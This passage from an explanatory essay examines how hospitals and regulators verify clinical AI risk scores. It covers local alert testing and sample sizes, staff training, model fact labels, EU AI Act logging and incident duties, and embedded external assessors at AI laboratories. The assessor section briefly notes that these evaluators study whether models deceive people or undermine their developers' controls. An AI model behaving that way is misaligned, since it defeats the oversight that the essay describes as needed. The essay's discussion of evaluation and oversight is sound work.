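1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.09

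so the true share probably lies between about 21% and 39%. The 47% is well outside that range and does not hold in this hospital.

The number of alerts matters a great deal. The table shows the interval when 30% of the reviewed alerts are right.

| Alerts reviewed | Alerts that were right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 10% to 50% |
| 50 | 15 | 17% to 43% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 34% |

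A hospital that stopped after 20 alerts could not have ruled out 47%. Running the system silently also helps, because once nurses respond to alerts, early treatment can make a correct alert look like a false one.

The hospital needs the instructions to work out what has gone wrong. According to them, the system flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If only 5% of this hospital's patients are ill, 1,000 patients include 50 who are ill. The system flags 40 of them and 95 healthy patients, so about 30% of its alerts are right, as the test found. The system then works as the provider described, and the hospital has a smaller share of ill patients than the provider's tests did. But if the hospital's records show that 10% of its patients are ill, the system is performing worse there than in the provider's tests, and the hospital should call the provider.

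At ten minutes a record, reviewing 100 alerts takes a doctor about 17 hours. Finding the patients the system misses takes far longer. In the hospital where 5% of patients are ill, 10 of the 865 patients without an alert are ill, so a doctor who reviewed 100 of those records would find about one ill patient.

Many American hospitals report running tests of this kind. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their record systems, according to ASTP (2025), the federal health IT office also known as ONC. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 82% assessed accuracy and 74% assessed bias. Fewer hospitals test most of the models they use. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals with such models had checked accuracy for all or most of them in 2024, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and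 56.9% had checked for bias.

These figures come from the hospitals' own answers, and they do not show how many records anyone reviewed or whether the system was tested before it went live. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the survey question as covering data from the "hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test at another hospital in the same chain, where the share of ill patients may be quite different.

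European evidence is thinner. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people who work on or with hospital AI in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden. Introducing a system often took many months and sometimes more than a year. Evaluations often required long testing and negotiation, and people were reluctant to spend that time on a product that might never be used routinely. One radiologist said trying out a new application sometimes wasn't worth it, even when the idea was good.

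Nurses can make little use of a local test until somebody writes down the result. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, designed the original one-page Model Facts label with this in mind. They want each new setting to have its own label, with results from local patients and a version number, approved by a hospital committee much as committees already oversee medicines. They compare these labels to local data on antibiotic resistance, which doctors use in preference to national averages. They also say that the label needs rigorous testing.

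### Training with the system's mistakes

In training, people can make a decision, find out that it was wrong and try again. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues came close to comparing a document alone with a document plus training in an experiment for *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). All participants first saw a card describing an AI system, how its developers had trained it and how accurate it was on broad categories of cases. Some then practised on examples chosen from the kinds of cases where people tend to trust the AI too much or too little. They saw whether each of their answers was right and received short rules about when to rely on the AI.

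The practice improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when people looked for traffic lights in blurry road images, and it did not slow them down. It was less effective for multiple-choice questions. Another group, which saw recommendations on when to trust the AI but had no practice, became slower and less accurate. That result contrasts with the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which sentences about an AI's weak spots helped people judge woodpeckers, so providers should test a message on users before showing it to everyone.

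A gain of 5 per cent is modest, and the participants were not clinicians using a system for months. Still, the practice helped people who already had a short, accurate description, which is the relevant comparison for a provider thinking of supplying only a manual.

Good examples of mistakes teach more than a warning that mistakes happen. Sendak and colleagues recall a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had been less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A trainer could show nurses this case and ask what they would do about a low score for a breathless patient with asthma. To prepare such a session for a new system, the trainer needs a list of its known failures, most of which has to come from the provider's documents.

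The AI Act has required some attention to training since February 2025, but lawmakers weakened the requirement in July 2026. Under the original Article 4, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and where they will use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

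A hospital could probably satisfy the new Article 4 with a general course on AI, but that would not teach a nurse that 0.7 is a rank. The studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed give little reason to expect general knowledge of AI to improve decisions. Article 26 is more demanding. It will require hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary training.

Training also takes a lot of staff time, and some staff avoid it. The head of IT at one hospital told Goerss and colleagues that doctors in particular did not do the training that AI systems need, for instance to adapt speech recognition to their own voices, though this is one manager's account of other people's behaviour. The interviews also describe high turnover among junior doctors, so a hospital that trains everyone once will soon have untrained staff again.

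### Information on the screen

A sentence on the screen can reach a nurse who has never opened the manual and missed the training day. It can also appear only for the patients it concerns, as Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions did. After the silent test, the hospital could replace the provider's average with its own result: "In this hospital, 30 of 100 alerts were right."

A hospital can show clinicians a message on the system's screen only if the provider has built a place for it, since hospitals usually cannot redesign a supplier's screen. The provider does that work once, and every customer benefits. Messages take up clinicians' attention every time they use the system, so the provider has to choose one or two, ideally after usability tests like those for medical devices.

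Sendak and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an alert reaches a doctor as a text message and the doctor may not realise that a model produced it. A text message has no room for a page of facts about the model, and Sendak and colleagues leave open how to present those facts.

Even a good screen needs a supporting document. One line on it can warn that scores are unreliable for dialysis patients, but a doctor who wants to know how unreliable they are, and whether the problem affects patients with milder kidney disease, needs a longer text.

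### Documents that readers can question

Some researchers have tried to make the document itself more like a test. An early proposal, *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), used the example of a language model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. In this design, a reader could type in a sentence and see the model's answer, look up the model's accuracy on a particular group of examples, or upload data and compare them with the data behind the model.

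For the ward's risk score, a doctor could enter an invented patient of 80 with a fast pulse, lower the age to 40 and watch the score change. The purchasing committee could upload last year's records and see how many alerts would have been right. That is more a local test with the provider's tools than a reading of documents, and like any local test, it needs clean records and a doctor's judgement of who was ill.

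Crisan and colleagues showed mock-ups of an interactive model card to ten experts, then gave a working prototype to 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning. All ten experts doubted that such analysts would understand an ordinary model card or know how to act on it. Most liked the layout of the interactive version. One objected that interactivity makes a card more subjective and wanted the standard part to remain visibly separate. The worry is sensible if a hospital later needs to prove what the provider told it, because readers who ask different questions will have seen different things.

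The interviews explored what people liked and understood, but did not measure whether they made better decisions. Interactive documents also help only readers who have a question, so they do not help a nurse who mistakes 0.7 for a probability and sees no reason to ask.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

All the measures described so far can go out of date when the system or the hospital changes. The AI Act therefore gives providers and deployers continuing duties for high-risk systems, mainly in Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73.

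| | Provider | Deployer, such as the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | Plan and run the collection and analysis of performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider |
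| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware, or 10 days after a death | Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

Medical devices are partly an exception. If a risk score harms a patient, the manufacturer reports the incident under device law, and the AI Act's own reporting duty then covers only breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. An employer's CV filter has no parallel reporting system.

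Logs can reveal a change before anyone knows its cause. For example, if the laboratory started testing every patient for lactate, a count of alerts would show the jump. Someone would have to link the logs to patients' records, as in the test before launch, to find out how many of the extra alerts were false.

Small samples make drift harder to detect. If the true share of correct alerts stays at 30%, a hospital that reviews 100 alerts a month will often see 25% one month and 35% the next. A single low month is therefore weak evidence of drift, and a hospital that reacted to every dip would waste a lot of effort. Several low months in a row are stronger evidence.

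Incident reports have a more basic weakness, because they depend on people noticing that something went wrong. When the system fails to flag a patient who then deteriorates, the staff see a sick patient, but nobody will record the missed alert unless somebody checks whether the system should have raised one.

The instructions also help hospitals monitor models. Article 13 requires them to explain how to collect and interpret the logs, and a hospital that does not know what performance to expect cannot recognise a decline. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 79% of US hospitals monitor models after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives a lower figure, 58.1%, probably because it counts only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models.

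### Assessors inside AI laboratories

A hospital can test an AI system's outputs, but it cannot inspect how the provider reached its figures. An independent assessor with access to the company could do that for all its customers. In autumn 2026, two of the largest AI laboratories began to admit such assessors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain preset categories, and it decides what falls into them.

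Outside assessors can examine evidence that a developer does not make public. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

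OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms for publication.

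| Assessor and company | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, similar to the company's own risk assessors | Sensitive information in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
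| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both assessors, Apollo and Transluce, may explain how such restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

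OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers complained that the programme falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time.

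Even when heavily redacted, these reports deserve more trust than a company's unsupported word, because someone outside the company has seen the evidence. But the reports are still documents, and readers have to trust the assessor's judgement, although the assessor has less reason than the company to flatter the product.

A hospital will learn little from these reports about the systems it uses. The assessors are studying whether a laboratory's models deceive people or undermine their developers' controls, and how well the laboratory would notice, rather than testing a finished product that summarises patients' records on a particular ward. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger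 one. These arrangements are irrelevant to a simple risk score with no language model inside. The nearest equivalent for such a score is the notified body, which examines the product but does not then check how it performs in each hospital.

### The case for documents

Documents are cheaper than any of these measures. A provider writes the instructions once and can send them to a thousand hospitals for almost nothing. A clinic with three doctors and no IT department receives the same text as a university hospital. Local tests and training take up every deployer's time, and embedded assessors are so expensive that only a few laboratories have any.

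Documents can also contain knowledge that a hospital is unlikely to gather from its own test. In the example, the hospital needs about 740 patients to collect 100 alerts. If the system fails badly for patients with a condition that affects one person in 1,000, there is nearly an even chance that the test will include none of them. A provider with data on 400,000 patients will have hundreds of such cases and can put a warning in the instructions.

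A written figure also gives a hospital something definite to hold the provider to. Few hospitals could reconstruct what a trainer told staff years earlier, but the document is still available when a court has to decide whether a product was defective or an authority has to decide whether a provider broke the law.

The other measures also depend on documents throughout. Without accurate instructions, a hospital would have to learn by trial and error on its patients what the provider already knows. Documentation should therefore come first, as its defenders say. It is much less clear that a hospital with a good document can do without the other measures, since most of what they add is information that did not exist when the provider wrote the document.

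### Can small deployers afford more?

Defenders of documentation may reply that only rich hospitals can do more than read the documents, and some evidence supports this. A study in *Health Affairs*, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger groups or built their own models. The study warns of a "growing digital divide". Small, rural and independent hospitals also lag in adopting predictive AI, according to ASTP, and a costly testing requirement could widen that gap.

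Some organisations lack the data to check a system, as well as the money. If a small hospital admits 60 patients a month, it will need about a year to collect 100 alerts, however much it spends. An employer with a CV filter is even worse off, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. It therefore can't count the filter's mistakes the way a hospital can.

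The objection is weaker against measures that providers pay for. A provider needs to build a clearer display, a set of practice cases and automatic logs only once, and can spread the cost over all its customers, as it does with the manual. A small clinic, which has nobody to work out what the manual leaves unclear, gains more from these measures than a large hospital does. If small deployers can do little for themselves, that is a reason to expect more of the provider's design.

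Local testing is harder to share. Small hospitals could pool their results, but an average across ten hospitals may be wrong for each one if their patients differ. They could also ask the provider to run the test on records they supply. This would save them the analysis, but the provider would be judging its own product.

A very small test is still worth doing, because it can catch a gross failure. If the true share of correct alerts were 47%, the chance that two or fewer of the first 20 would be right is about 1 in 2,000. A rural hospital could review 20 records in an afternoon, and a result that low would give it good reason to stop using the system. The same test would probably not distinguish 47% from 30%, so the hospital would still have to rely on the provider's figures for differences of that size.
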